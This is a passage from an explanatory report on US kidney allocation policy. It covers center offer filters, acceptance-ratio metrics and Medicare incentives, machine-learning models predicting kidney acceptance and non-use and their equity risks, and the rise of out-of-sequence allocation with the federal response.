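The default filters exempt children, medically urgent patients, those with a perfect tissue match, and those with a cPRA above 90%. The cPRA exemption should protect many women. Older adults have no automatic exemption, although they often have the most to gain from the kidneys that filters tend to remove. A center can choose to exempt patients by age, EPTS, blood type or waiting time.

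In the short run, filters may take little from a patient, because the center was not transplanting these kidneys anyway. The greater loss is the chance that the center will start accepting them. In its *Public Comment Proposal* (2023), a letter to the OPTN, the American Society of Nephrology warned that default filters could leave a center's habits "trapped in amber." It also pointed out that surgeons at the same center differ in which kidneys they accept. If three cautious surgeons and one bold one share on-call duty, a filter built on their combined record could block kidneys that the bold one would have taken.

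Yu and colleagues suggest that filters could create a downward spiral. A center cannot accept an offer that the software has blocked, so it never records the acceptances that would lead the next update to drop the filter. If the center also refuses most of the offers it still receives, later updates may add more filters. Its patients would then have access to a shrinking pool of kidneys, unlike patients at centers that accept more offers.

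The main argument for filters is that they help patients at other centers. A kidney that skips 20 unwilling centers reaches a willing one sooner and in better condition, and the person who receives it may well be older or have waited a long time. The National Academies recommended requiring more refined filters for this reason, and UNOS's *New policy aims to speed kidney acceptance rates, increase transplants* describes default filters as the first phase of a possible move to mandatory filters. The argument is strong for kidneys that a center would never use, but weaker for filters based on 20 donors and one year of data.

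Patients could protect themselves by choosing another center, but only if they knew which kidneys theirs was filtering out. The American Society of Nephrology asked for each center's filters to be made public in a form patients could understand. Hospitals in Medicare's kidney payment program must review acceptance criteria with their Medicare patients every six months, but CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) has since specified that this means the patient's own criteria, not the center's offer filters.

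The monitoring figures that the OPTN committee reviewed in 2025 do not compare patients by race, age or sex. Filters apply to a whole center, so any racial effect would come mainly from where Black, Hispanic and White patients are listed and how cautious those centers are.

### Comparing a center with the national norm

SRTR's rating starts with a model that estimates the probability that an average center would accept each offer. The model's inputs include the donor's quality, the candidate's characteristics and place on the match run, and the distance to the donor. SRTR uses separate equations for children and adults, and divides the adult offers by donor quality. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* describes machine-learning models that researchers are developing to make a similar prediction, but SRTR uses its model to judge past decisions rather than to guide new ones.

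Adding up the probabilities for all of a center's offers gives its expected number of acceptances. The rating is a ratio, for which Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *MPSC Metric* (2023) gives the formula:

Ratio = (accepted + 2) ÷ (expected + 2)

Adding two to both the actual and predicted numbers of acceptances keeps a small center's rating from changing sharply. A center that accepts no offers when the model predicts two acceptances scores 0.5 instead of zero. If a center accepts 78 offers when the model predicts 98, its ratio is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80, so it accepted about a fifth fewer than an average center would have.

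A center's acceptance ratio counts only offers of kidneys that were eventually transplanted. It also leaves out offers that a filter blocked, so a center can improve its ratio without accepting more kidneys. Suppose a center gets 400 fairly attractive offers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance at an average center, and 600 difficult ones, each with a 1.5% chance. It accepts 34 of the attractive offers and none of the difficult ones.

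| | No filter | Difficult offers filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Offers counted | 1,000 | 400 |
| Expected acceptances | 49 | 40 |
| Actual acceptances | 34 | 34 |
| Ratio | 0.71 | 0.86 |

In September 2024, a presenter told the OPTN's safety committee that a bypassed offer is better for a center's rating than a refusal, according to the OPTN (2024) meeting summary. The committee's vice chair said that centers without filters would be at a disadvantage. But the effect did not appear in the 2020 pilot, where Toll and colleagues found that the ratios of centers using filters followed the national trend.

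The ratio also compares each center with average practice. If nearly every center refuses a type of kidney that would help patients, the model gives those offers a low probability of acceptance, and a center that refuses them looks normal. Likewise, if the model includes a patient characteristic, a center can be as reluctant as the national average to accept kidneys for patients with that characteristic without hurting its rating.

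### What centers gain by accepting more

Until recently, the OPTN judged centers only on how their patients did after transplant, which gave them a reason to refuse risky kidneys. Relaxing that pressure had little effect on acceptance. *The Impact of Changes in OPTN Oversight of Kidney Programs* (Wey, Salkowski and colleagues, 2019) compared offers before and after the OPTN eased its oversight in March 2017. The odds of acceptance rose by 5% for lower-risk kidneys and by 4% for higher-risk ones, though the second increase could be due to chance.

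The OPTN began using the acceptance ratio in its reviews in July 2023, according to UNOS's *Nation’s transplant system acts to maximize organ use* (2023). A center with a somewhat low ratio gets a notice and an offer of help, and one with a very low ratio faces a mandatory inquiry. In March 2024, SRTR (2024) proposed adding a rating for offer acceptance to its public report on each center, so that patients could compare centers.

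Medicare has attached money to the same ratio. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model began on July 1, 2025, and runs for six years. Participation is compulsory for the hospitals that CMS selected, 103 of them at the outset, according to Danford (2024), in *HHS finalizes rule to expand kidney transplant access*. Each hospital gets a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the number of transplants, 20 for the acceptance ratio and 20 for how well its transplanted kidneys last. A hospital that scores above 60 receives a bonus:

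Bonus = (score − 60) ÷ 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

Each point above 60 is therefore worth $375 per Medicare transplant. Since July 2026, the count has included patients with private Medicare Advantage plans. Low-scoring hospitals can owe up to $2,000 per transplant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes 6-year kidney transplant model with concessions to hospital lobby*.

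A hospital can earn acceptance points by ranking well nationally or by improving. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, a hospital gets 15 points if it raises its acceptance ratio to at least 120% of its level in the last baseline year. If a hospital does 100 Medicare transplants and already scores 65, those 15 points would add $562,500 to its bonus.

The center in the filter example would qualify, because 0.86 is 21% higher than 0.71. Medicare's rule, like SRTR's, leaves out bypassed offers. But filtering by itself would not earn the 60 points for transplant numbers, so a hospital that wants a large bonus still has to do more transplants. That makes the payment model a better incentive than the acceptance ratio alone.

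Neither the ratio nor the payment depends on which patients benefit. Suppose the model predicts that a center will accept 50 offers for its Black patients and 50 for its White patients, but the center accepts 40 and 60, respectively. Its overall ratio is still 1, the same as an average center's. Hospitals in the Medicare program could submit voluntary plans for reducing such gaps until June 2026, when CMS removed that option, citing an executive order against diversity programs and the time the plans took.

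## Machine learning that predicts acceptance and non-use

Researchers have built machine-learning models that predict what centers will do with a kidney, mainly to help OPOs find a willing center before the kidney has spent too long on ice. Some predict whether a kidney will go unused, some whether a center will accept it for a particular candidate, and some how many offers it will need before a center accepts it. All of them are trained on centers' past decisions, so they can reproduce bad habits as well as sound medical judgment.

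### Whether a kidney will go unused

DonorNet made OPOs offer every kidney in the same systematic way, whatever its quality, which slowed the placement of the least attractive ones. Massie, Desai and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Distribution Efficiency of Hard‐to‐Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, responded with a model that estimated the chance that a kidney would go unused or spend more than 36 hours outside the body. They used data on 39,035 adult kidneys recovered between 2005 and 2008, according to Medical Xpress (2010). The model was right about 80% of the time when it predicted one of these outcomes, and equally often when it predicted neither. About 73% of all the kidneys avoided both outcomes, so its predictions of neither were only modestly more accurate than assuming that every kidney would be placed promptly.

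Zhou and colleagues tested a non-use model on new kidneys in 2019. In *KDPI-Based Kidney Discard Risk Assessment* (2020), Mehrotra, Barah and Bui combined the KDPI with other donor traits and biopsy results. Scarring in more than 20% of a kidney's filters multiplied the odds of non-use by 16. In 2021, Barah and Mehrotra moved from regression to machine learning, including random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts kidneys with a series of yes-or-no questions. It can find combinations of traits that a simple regression misses.

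In *Improving deceased donor kidney utilization*, Li, Tunç and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model simple enough for OPOs to use. They had data on 117,747 kidneys recovered between 2016 and September 2021, 20.1% of which went unused. Their random forest used the KDRI and nine other inputs, such as the donor's age, creatinine and history of high blood pressure. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.90. Like the c-statistic, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen unused kidney a higher risk of non-use than a randomly chosen transplanted one.

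The model predicted non-use better than the KDRI alone. With the cutoff set to identify half of the unused kidneys, it wrongly flagged about 5,500 fewer transplanted kidneys than the KDRI did. But its performance dropped when Li and colleagues trained it on 48 OPOs and tested it on the other ten. The AUROC fell to 0.83, and the share of unused kidneys it identified fell from 69% to 43%.

Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, added a new kind of input, the refusals other centers had already sent. They trained random forests on 19,695 donors from January 2022 to June 2023 and tested them on 6,090 donors from the following six months. The forecasts improved as more information came in. In the table, clamping is when surgeons stop the donor's blood flow and cold storage begins.

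| Information available to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Donor's history, before any offer | 0.87 |
| At clamping, with refusals so far | 0.90 |
| Three hours later, with biopsy results but no refusals | 0.88 |
| Three hours later, with biopsy results and refusals | 0.91 |
| Six hours after clamping, with biopsy results and refusals | 0.92 |

Refusals sent by the time of clamping were more informative than biopsy results that arrived hours later. The most useful were those in which a center turned the kidney down for more than five patients at once. By clamping, an average of 5.6 centers had done this for donors whose kidneys all went unused, compared with 0.7 for donors whose kidneys OPOs placed in list order. The researchers reasoned that a mass refusal is a sign of a problem with the kidney, whereas a refusal for one patient may mean only that the kidney was a poor match for that patient.

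AUROC figures from different groups of kidneys are hard to compare. *Prediction of High-Risk Donors for Kidney Discard and Nonrecovery* (2024) reported an AUROC of 0.70 with donor data, barely above the 0.69 from the KDPI alone. Models using the free-text notes on each donor did worse, at 0.60 to 0.62. The study included only donors whose kidneys had been offered to one center, and just 20% to 30% of them had a kidney transplanted anywhere, so it probably included few of the best donors, whose kidneys are easy to classify.

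### Whether a center will accept for a particular candidate

The first machine-learning tools for surgeons forecast what would follow from accepting or declining a kidney, but left the decision to the surgeon. *MIT Sloan Professors Develop Data-Based Model for Transplant Decisions* (Black, 2017) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model, trained on ten years of UNOS data, that estimated a patient's chance of being offered a kidney of a given quality within a given time, with an AUROC of 0.87. Dimitris Bertsimas, one of its developers, said that people are "generally overly optimistic" about how soon a better kidney will come. UNOS's next-offer forecast now does a similar job.

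An acceptance model predicts whether a transplant center will accept a kidney offer. The largest study, *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* (Martinez, Nasir and colleagues at UNOS and Microsoft, 2026), began with 218 million kidney offers from January 2015 to June 2022. The researchers removed bypassed offers and all offers after the final acceptance, which left 14.2 million. Centers had refused about 105 of these offers for every one they accepted.

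The inputs were mostly the donor and candidate characteristics that SRTR uses in its ratings. The researchers left out the candidate's place on the match run because they expected OPOs to use the predictions to reorder or skip candidates. They trained the models on offers up to June 23, 2021 and tested them on offers from the following year.

The main measure of the models' performance was average precision, which is based on a list of all the offers, sorted from the highest predicted chance of acceptance to the lowest. For each offer that a center accepted, precision is the share of acceptances among the offers from the top of the list down to that one. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect model scores 1, and a random order would score about 0.01 here because centers accepted about 1% of offers.

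| Model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0645 |
| XGBoost | 0.0907 |
| XGBoost with transport data | 0.0940 |

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Adding transport data, which included the number of commercial airports near the OPO, helped slightly more than adding the past record of the OPO or the hospital. Balancing the training data to have equal numbers of acceptances and refusals made no difference.

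The best model therefore did nearly ten times better than chance but still performed poorly. With the cutoff set to catch 10% of acceptances, centers accepted only 21% of the offers that XGBoost flagged, compared with 15% for logistic regression. Martinez and colleagues roughly estimate that with a precision of 20%, it would take five offers to place a kidney. At present, the median accepted kidney goes to the 18th candidate on the match run, and the mean position is 665 because some kidneys are accepted very far down the list. But five offers would be enough only when the model had flagged someone willing to accept, and at that cutoff it misses 90% of acceptances.

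Changes in the allocation system may have hurt the results, since the whole test year came after the 250-mile circle began but only about three months of the training data did. In a test within the training years, average precision was about 0.145.

Results also differed by candidates' race and age. At the cutoff the researchers used to compare groups, centers had accepted 26% of the flagged offers for Black candidates and 40% of those for White candidates, although the two groups' overall acceptance rates were almost identical. The model flagged 1.0% of the accepted offers for Black candidates, 1.8% of those for White candidates and none of those for children. Martinez and colleagues conclude that even their best models would bring no clear, equitable benefit over the current rules.

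### Why rare acceptances flatter a weak model

The same study reports a respectable AUROC of 0.832 but an average precision of only 0.0645 for logistic regression, its weakest model. To see how both can be true, suppose centers accept 100 out of 10,000 offers, and three models predict which ones.

| | Always predicts refusal | Flags only 50 offers | Classifies 96% of each kind correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
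| Offers flagged as likely acceptances | 0 | 50 | 492 |
| Flagged offers that centers accept | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Acceptances missed | 100 | 90 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 98.7% | 96% |
| Precision (share of flagged offers accepted) | None flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Recall (share of acceptances caught) | 0% | 10% | 96% |

The first model has the highest accuracy even though it is useless, because 99% of the offers end in refusal. The third model is by far the best but has the lowest accuracy. Four out of five offers it flags still end in refusal, because it flags 4% of the 9,900 refusals (396 offers) and 96% of the 100 acceptances (96 offers).

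AUROC does not reward the first model, but it also does not reflect how many refusals there are. An AUROC of 0.832 means that an accepted offer ranks above 83.2% of refused offers on average. With 9,900 refusals, the other 16.8% is about 1,660 refused offers ranked above the accepted one. An OPO that called centers in the model's order could make many calls before reaching one that would accept.

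Non-use is common enough for AUROC to be more informative, though accuracy can still mislead. In Guan's test data, 77% of donors had at least one kidney transplanted, so predicting that outcome for every donor would have been 77% accurate. The model that used only the donor's history was 79% accurate.

A deep-learning predictor from Missouri University of Science and Technology estimates the chance that a particular kidney will be accepted for a particular candidate. Ashiku (2022) presented it as decision support for transplant centers in *Identifying AI Opportunities in Donor Kidney Acceptance*. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the predictor was trained on kidney matches between 2014 and 2018 and reached 96% accuracy in testing.

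If about 1% of the test offers were acceptances, as in real match runs, predicting refusal every time would score about 99%, which is better than the predictor's 96%. If the developers had balanced acceptances and refusals in the test data, 96% would reflect real skill, but in daily use the predictor would probably resemble the third model in the table. Martinez and colleagues criticize an earlier paper from the same university, *Machine Learning Models and Big Data Tools for Evaluating Kidney Acceptance* (Ashiku, 2021), for resampling its test data as well as its training data. That paper covers earlier models, so the criticism doesn't show how the developers tested the later predictor.

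One published example suggests that the predictions run far too high. Telukunta and colleagues show the predictor's output for a kidney with a KDPI of 18 and ten possible recipients. The predicted chances of acceptance were between 49% and 97%, and averaged 71%. The woman who received the kidney had a predicted chance of 59%, and six of the other nine had higher ones. Centers accept good kidneys more readily than most kidneys, and some of the nine may never have received an offer. Still, an average of 71% is hard to reconcile with real acceptance rates, and it is what one might expect from a model trained on roughly equal numbers of acceptances and refusals.

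*Implementation of Novel Machine-Learning Techniques to Tailor Donornet® Organ Offers* (Perez-Ortiz and Elias, 2019) used about 45,000 past offers to Massachusetts General Hospital. Several of its models predicted with 100% accuracy whether that hospital or another one would accept. This result is suspicious because the repeated-offer test by UNOS showed that people are less predictable than that. The inputs probably included information that revealed the outcome, such as something staff recorded after the decision.

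### How many offers a kidney will need

Martinez and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of rare acceptances by predicting whether a center will accept a kidney early or late in the match run. Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. They used 20 million kidney offers from 16,408 donors, made between February 2018 and August 2019, to predict the number of offers before an acceptance.

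About a quarter of the kidneys were never accepted. If an OPO stopped offering a kidney after 300 refusals, we know only that it would have needed more than 300 offers. Leaving such kidneys out would make placement look easier than it is, and so would recording 300 as the number of offers needed. The researchers therefore used survival models, which can use incomplete counts. Medical researchers use the same methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

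The models used donor characteristics and summary data on the candidates, including their time on dialysis, cPRA, expected survival and distance from the donor. A random survival forest performed best. The paper reports its c-statistic as 0.869 in the results section and 0.882 in the abstract.

An OPO would use the prediction to decide how many candidates to contact at once. All their centers would have the same deadline, and the kidney would go to the highest-ranked candidate whose center accepted. Smaller batches can delay placement, but larger ones make more surgeons evaluate kidneys that their patients will not get. In a simulation, batches of the predicted size cut the average delay from 17.4 hours to 1.6. With a more cautious setting, the delay was 5.0 hours and there were about 14 unnecessary offers per kidney.

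The real saving would probably be smaller. The 17.4 hours came from actual practice, but the simulation assumed that each batch took exactly an hour and that every center would give the same answer as before. The inputs are also a problem because the candidate averages cover only the people who received offers. Candidates with long dialysis tend to rank near the top, so the average falls as an OPO works down the list. Candidates averaged 7.7 years on dialysis in the paper's easiest example, which the model expected to take five offers, and 2.1 years in the hardest, at 328 offers.

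An OPO making its first offer could not calculate those averages, because it would not yet know how far down the list it would have to go. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that using the actual offer history may bias the predictions. The inputs probably contain information about the outcome being predicted, which would make the model look more accurate than it would be in use.

This approach is clearly fairer than predicting each candidate's acceptance, because it changes how quickly an OPO moves down the match run, but the kidney still goes to the highest-ranked willing candidate.

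### How a forecast can repeat past inequity

An acceptance model's training label, the outcome it learns to predict, is whether a center accepted the kidney, not whether the patient would have been better off with it. Telukunta and colleagues explain that researchers use surgeons' decisions because the true outcomes take years to record. Surgeons helped validate the Missouri predictor, but their agreement with it does not show that its predictions reflect what is best for patients, because the model learned from surgeons' decisions.

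*A kidney offer acceptance decision tool* (Wey, Salkowski and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,000 offers that centers had declined and estimated that accepting would typically have given the patient a better chance of being alive three years later. A model trained to predict acceptance would still treat all 5,000 refusals as correct answers. Some no doubt were correct, since the benefit shrank or disappeared for kidneys with a high KDPI, for candidates with high priority and in places with a good local supply of kidneys.

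Their AUROC for patient survival was 0.69, well below the roughly 0.90 researchers get for non-use. Doctors' decisions seem easier to predict than patient survival, which makes it tempting to train models to predict refusals even when survival is the better target.

Non-use also depends partly on human decisions, as the comparison with France suggested. In a model trained on American data, the effect of American caution therefore appears as a property of the kidney.

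Race can enter these models directly, as an input, or indirectly, through other variables. The Missouri predictor's inputs include social demographics as well as medical facts. Neither Li's final model nor Guan's lists the donor's race as an input, but both use the KDRI, which still contained the term for Black donors in the years studied. Retraining the models with the current KDRI would remove that term's influence, but race could still enter through a candidate's time on dialysis, blood type and location, which all differ by race.

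Some tests for bias detect only direct effects. *Assessment of Potential Bias in Kidney Transplant Acceptance Decision* examined a Missouri model and found no significant difference in its predictions across racial combinations of donor and recipient. The recipient's or donor's sex changed the predicted probability by less than 1% on average. When a related study changed only the donor's sex in 18,029 records, a second Missouri model's predicted risk of non-use changed significantly. Changing one entry in a record is a good way to find out whether a model uses that entry. But changing a patient's race leaves their years on dialysis the same, so the test cannot detect racial bias that comes through time on dialysis.

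The greatest danger is in acting on the predictions. Dzieran and Dagli suggest in *Developing Deep Learning Models for OPOs and Transplant Centers* that OPOs could save time by not sending offers that centers are very unlikely to accept. Suppose a center has accepted 2% of offers for its White patients and 1% of comparable offers for its Black patients, for no good medical reason. A model could learn both rates, directly or through proxies for race. If an OPO then skipped every candidate whose predicted chance of acceptance was below 1.5%, Black patients at that center would miss offers that comparable White patients would still receive.

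Because of a difference of one percentage point, the center's Black patients now get no offers of these kidneys. The center therefore accepts none for them, which makes the forecast appear right. As with offer filters, new data would not correct the mistake. Martinez and colleagues removed bypassed offers before training, sensibly, because no center had answered them, but the same step would remove the skipped patients from the next model's data.

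A forecast of non-use can likewise make non-use more likely. In Guan's model, good kidneys that many centers had refused for several patients at once got about the same predicted risk as poor kidneys with few such refusals. If surgeons saw the predicted risk, a cautious center's refusals could make the next center more cautious, and each new refusal would raise the predicted risk further. Guan and colleagues accept that refusals may contain human biases, but reply that clinical data are biased too and that refusals also reflect real problems missing from the national records, such as unusual anatomy, surgical damage or a risk of cancer.

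### How a forecast could help

The same forecast can have the opposite effect if the OPO uses it to place the kidney. Guan and colleagues want OPOs to identify hard-to-place kidneys early and send them quickly to centers that will use them, under open rules that would replace each OPO's private judgment about when to depart from the list order. A forecast of a 70% risk of non-use could then help prevent that outcome by prompting the OPO to get the kidney to a willing center in time.

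Li and colleagues describe an earlier national project, launched in July 2019, that sent kidneys with a KDPI of at least 80 to centers with a record of accepting such kidneys. It did not increase the number used. They blame a vague definition of "hard-to-place" and the fact that the project stepped in only after many local and regional centers had refused. The newer models address both problems. They separate used from unused kidneys even among those with similar KDPI scores, and can do so before or soon after the first offer.

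Models can also be used to find refusals or failures that the kidney's condition doesn't explain. Li and colleagues looked at 12,916 kidneys with a predicted risk of non-use above 75% and found that 16% were transplanted. At the OPOs with the best record, 28% were transplanted, and for kidneys with the same predicted risk, the odds of transplant were about twice those at a comparison group of OPOs. Some of this difference may come from nearby transplant centers that are more willing to accept high-risk kidneys, or from better flight connections. The difference still gives regulators a reason to look at what the successful OPOs do.

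The same comparison could work for patients. If refusals exceeded predictions by more for Black candidates than for White candidates in similar health who were offered similar kidneys, that would be a reason to investigate. The predictions would have to come from a model that did not build the racial difference into its expected refusal rates.

Whether to use a forecast therefore depends heavily on what it changes. Speeding up the placement of a kidney that is likely to go unused puts few patients at risk, provided that higher-ranked candidates still get a real chance to accept it. Skipping patients because a model predicts they will refuse takes away that chance, and the acceptance models are too inaccurate to justify doing so.

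It is still uncertain whether faster placement would save many kidneys, because Guan, Li and Berry all worked from past records. OPOs would also need to keep better records. The national data currently show when a kidney was transplanted after an OPO departed from the list order, but not when an OPO tried this and failed to place the kidney. If a kidney saved by faster placement enters the next training set only as "transplanted", the model will learn that similar kidneys are easy to place and may stop flagging them.

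## Kidneys given outside the list order

An OPO can run out of time before it reaches a center that will accept the kidney. The kidney deteriorates on ice as refusals accumulate, and the delay causes more refusals. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that centers start citing biopsy results as a reason for refusal about two hours after surgeons remove the kidney, and that refusals because of time on ice rise substantially after four hours. By then, the OPO has offered a kidney at risk of non-use to fewer than 17 centers on average.

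Some OPOs therefore stop following the match run and look for a center that is likely to accept. They usually make an open offer, which lets the center give the kidney to any of its patients. Candidates ranked higher at other centers lose their chance at the kidney, and their surgeons may never learn that it was available.

Researchers usually blame the rise in giving kidneys outside the list order on the 250-mile circle and on new federal performance measures, which pressure OPOs to get more organs transplanted, according to *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*.

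### The rise since 2020

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. They treated a kidney as out of sequence if the OPO had recorded bypassing a candidate ranked above the recipient on the match run. The last two rows of the table cover only kidneys for which the same donor's other kidney went to a patient in list order.

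| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | 328 | 789 | 2,089 | 3,489 | 4,595 |
| Median list position of the first bypass | 393 | 66 | 46 | 27 | 28 |
| Median number of centers offered the kidney before it | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The 4,595 kidneys in 2024 made up 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. Among all out-of-sequence kidneys, including those where the donor's other kidney was also given out of sequence, the median list position of the first candidate skipped fell from 466 to 29.

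Other studies give lower totals. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* counts 2,931 for 2023. The gap probably comes from coding, because Yu and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "open offer" in the notes that OPOs type when they choose the code for "other".

Across all organs, OPOs skipped patients for 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, and 15.2% of allocations in June 2025 were out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

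*Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence in 2022 and 2023 ranged from 0% to 43% across OPOs. Five OPOs accounted for 29% of all out-of-sequence placements nationally.

### Whether the bypasses were needed

OPOs tend to choose harder-to-place kidneys for out-of-sequence placement. Guan and colleagues applied their non-use model to donors from late 2023, using the information an OPO would have when surgeons stopped the donor's blood flow. The average predicted risk of non-use was 22% for donors whose kidneys were placed in list order, 40% for those with a kidney placed out of sequence and 72% for those whose kidneys went unused. The out-of-sequence group had a higher predicted risk than the in-order group within every KDPI band. The 40% may be too low,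 because the model learned from records that count kidneys as used even if they would have gone unused without out-of-sequence placement.

Many of these kidneys had also been offered to multiple centers in list order first. Liyanage and colleagues report that 51% of them had been declined by at least ten centers before the OPO left the match run, and 4.5% had not been declined by any.

The evidence against out-of-sequence allocation comes mainly from pairs of kidneys from the same donor. Yu and colleagues studied 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors who each had at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence. For about half of the donors, one kidney was allocated in list order and the other was not. The kidney allocated in order typically went to the ninth candidate, so the donor's history had evidently not deterred every center. OPOs still stopped following the list for the other kidney soon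 afterwards.

If an OPO was struggling to find a willing center for a donor's second kidney, the obvious one to try was the center that had just accepted the first, but only 14.8% of second kidneys went there in 2024. Over the whole study, second kidneys that went to a different center traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same center. The out-of-sequence kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours on ice, compared with 19.4 hours for the other kidneys from the same donors.

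Some of this has innocent explanations. A center may not want to take the same risk twice, or may have no second patient ready. One kidney may have an injury or unusual anatomy that is missing from the national records. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant, made up 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in these pairs and 42% of their partners.

Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in recipient or kidney survival between the two groups. That doesn't show that the bypasses were unnecessary, because an OPO trying to place a kidney that would otherwise go unused also hopes for a normal result. The early timing of the bypasses is better evidence that they were unnecessary. An OPO that leaves the list at position 28 has rarely established that it can't place the kidney by following the list, particularly when it has just placed the donor's other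 kidney in order.

These pairs supplied only 38% of out-of-sequence kidneys, and probably the ones least likely to have gone unused if offered in sequence. Guan and colleagues found that donors with both kidneys placed out of sequence generally had a higher predicted risk of non-use than donors with only one placed that way.

The national trend also doesn't settle whether bypasses save kidneys. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* argues against the practice because non-use rose along with bypasses, but OPOs were also recovering more kidneys of marginal quality. The records also omit failed bypasses and seldom give a useful reason for successful ones. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the University of Wisconsin's own transplants, had no standardized data on why the kidneys were allocated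 out of sequence.

### Who receives the kidneys

The table uses figures from Yu and colleagues to compare the recipients of 4,313 out-of-sequence kidneys with the recipients of the partner kidneys. Race and Hispanic ethnicity are recorded separately, so the groups overlap.

| Recipients, 2020–2024 | Out of sequence | In list order |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 60 | 57 |
| Women | 33.9% | 43.1% |
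| Black | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| White | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Asian | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Hispanic | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Private insurance | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| College degree | 29.9% | 25.5% |
| Transplant before dialysis | 17.1% | 10.2% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If the out-of-sequence kidneys had gone to the same mix of patients as their partner kidneys, Black patients would have received 340 more of them over the five years, and women 397 more. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for Hispanic patients.

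A similar gap would appear even if centers chose recipients at random. The match run puts people who have been on dialysis for a long time near the top, and they are more often Black and less often privately insured. A kidney given out of sequence is therefore likely to go to someone with less time on dialysis. Black patients received about 32% of all out-of-sequence kidneys in the study, close to their 30.5% share of the waiting list in 2024 but below their 36.4% share of that year's deceased-donor recipients. These figures show that patients lose the priority they earned from years on dialysis when kidneys are given out of sequence, but not that surgeons preferred White patients.

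Some of the choice may be medical. A kidney that has been on ice for a day needs a patient who can come in at once and cope if it is slow to start working, and a healthier patient who is not yet on dialysis may be a better fit. This defense would be stronger if most of the kidneys were poor, but 41% of those placed out of sequence between 2020 and 2023 had a KDPI below 50, according to *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*. Only 7% of those placed under the circle system scored above 85, according to *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*.

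Sumit Mohan of Columbia University and his colleagues found a similar social pattern in a 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were more likely to be older, privately insured, Hispanic and not on dialysis, according to *Health Equity*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. The finding on Hispanic patients conflicts with the paired study, so the evidence on this group is unsettled.

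The findings on sex also depend on the comparison group. Liyanage and colleagues compared recipients with the candidates whom the OPO had skipped, and found recipients more likely to be female, as well as Asian and older. Yet women receive a smaller share of out-of-sequence kidneys than of the partner kidneys from the same donors. Antibodies probably explain the difference. Women with many antibodies are missing from most match runs, so there are fewer women to skip. When they do match a donor, they rank near the top and often get the kidney in order.

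A patient's access to these kidneys also depends on where they are listed. Liyanage and colleagues found that out-of-sequence kidneys went disproportionately to large centers, and to centers whose waiting lists had more White, fewer Hispanic and more educated patients. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports regular partnerships between particular OPOs and centers, some of them far apart. A patient at a center without such a partnership may miss out on kidneys that go to a center with one, even if both centers treat their own patients fairly.

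### The federal response

OPOs had relied on a clause in the federal transplant rules that allows departures from the list order to avoid wasting an organ. On February 21, 2025, HRSA told the OPTN that the clause does not authorize OPOs to skip patients and applies only to transplant centers, for example when the intended recipient turns out to be too ill for surgery.

In a directive included in the same letter, the health secretary told OPTN to tighten its policies and definitions, including by banning "batched organ offers", and to propose a plan for enforcing them. OPTN also had to open the approved experiments in faster placement to public view and propose a tool showing how often OPOs skip patients.

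In its reply that March, OPTN estimated that revising the codes for refusals and bypasses would take 14 to 19 months. Its operations committee argued that the directive would not solve the whole problem, because OPOs were trying to keep organs from going unused in a system that could not handle more complex donors, while Medicare's rules encouraged them to pursue such donors.

HRSA (2025) replied on May 30 that the plan lacked urgency. It ordered a public web page and dashboard, and told the OPTN to look for patterns across each member's allocations instead of reviewing each case separately. On August 27, 2025, the health department launched the dashboard, which covered six organ types.

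The pressure seems to have reduced bypasses. The chair of the board's working group reported in April 2026 that they had fallen since 2025, although the meeting summary gives no figure (OPTN, 2026). The Kidney Transplant Collaborative reports that non-use also fell in 2025, which is weak evidence that bypasses had not been saving large numbers of kidneys. If they had been, non-use should have risen as OPOs cut back. However, OPOs may have recovered fewer marginal kidneys that year, which would also have lowered non-use.

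The working group also presented criteria for an expedited pathway, a lawful way to quickly place kidneys that are hard to place for clinical or logistical reasons. It had written a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record, which would let auditors see failed attempts. But several parts of the work were still in development or paused, some because they depend on rebuilding the matching software. The OPTN's recent approvals include no change to kidney ranking, so the pathway apparently remains a proposal.

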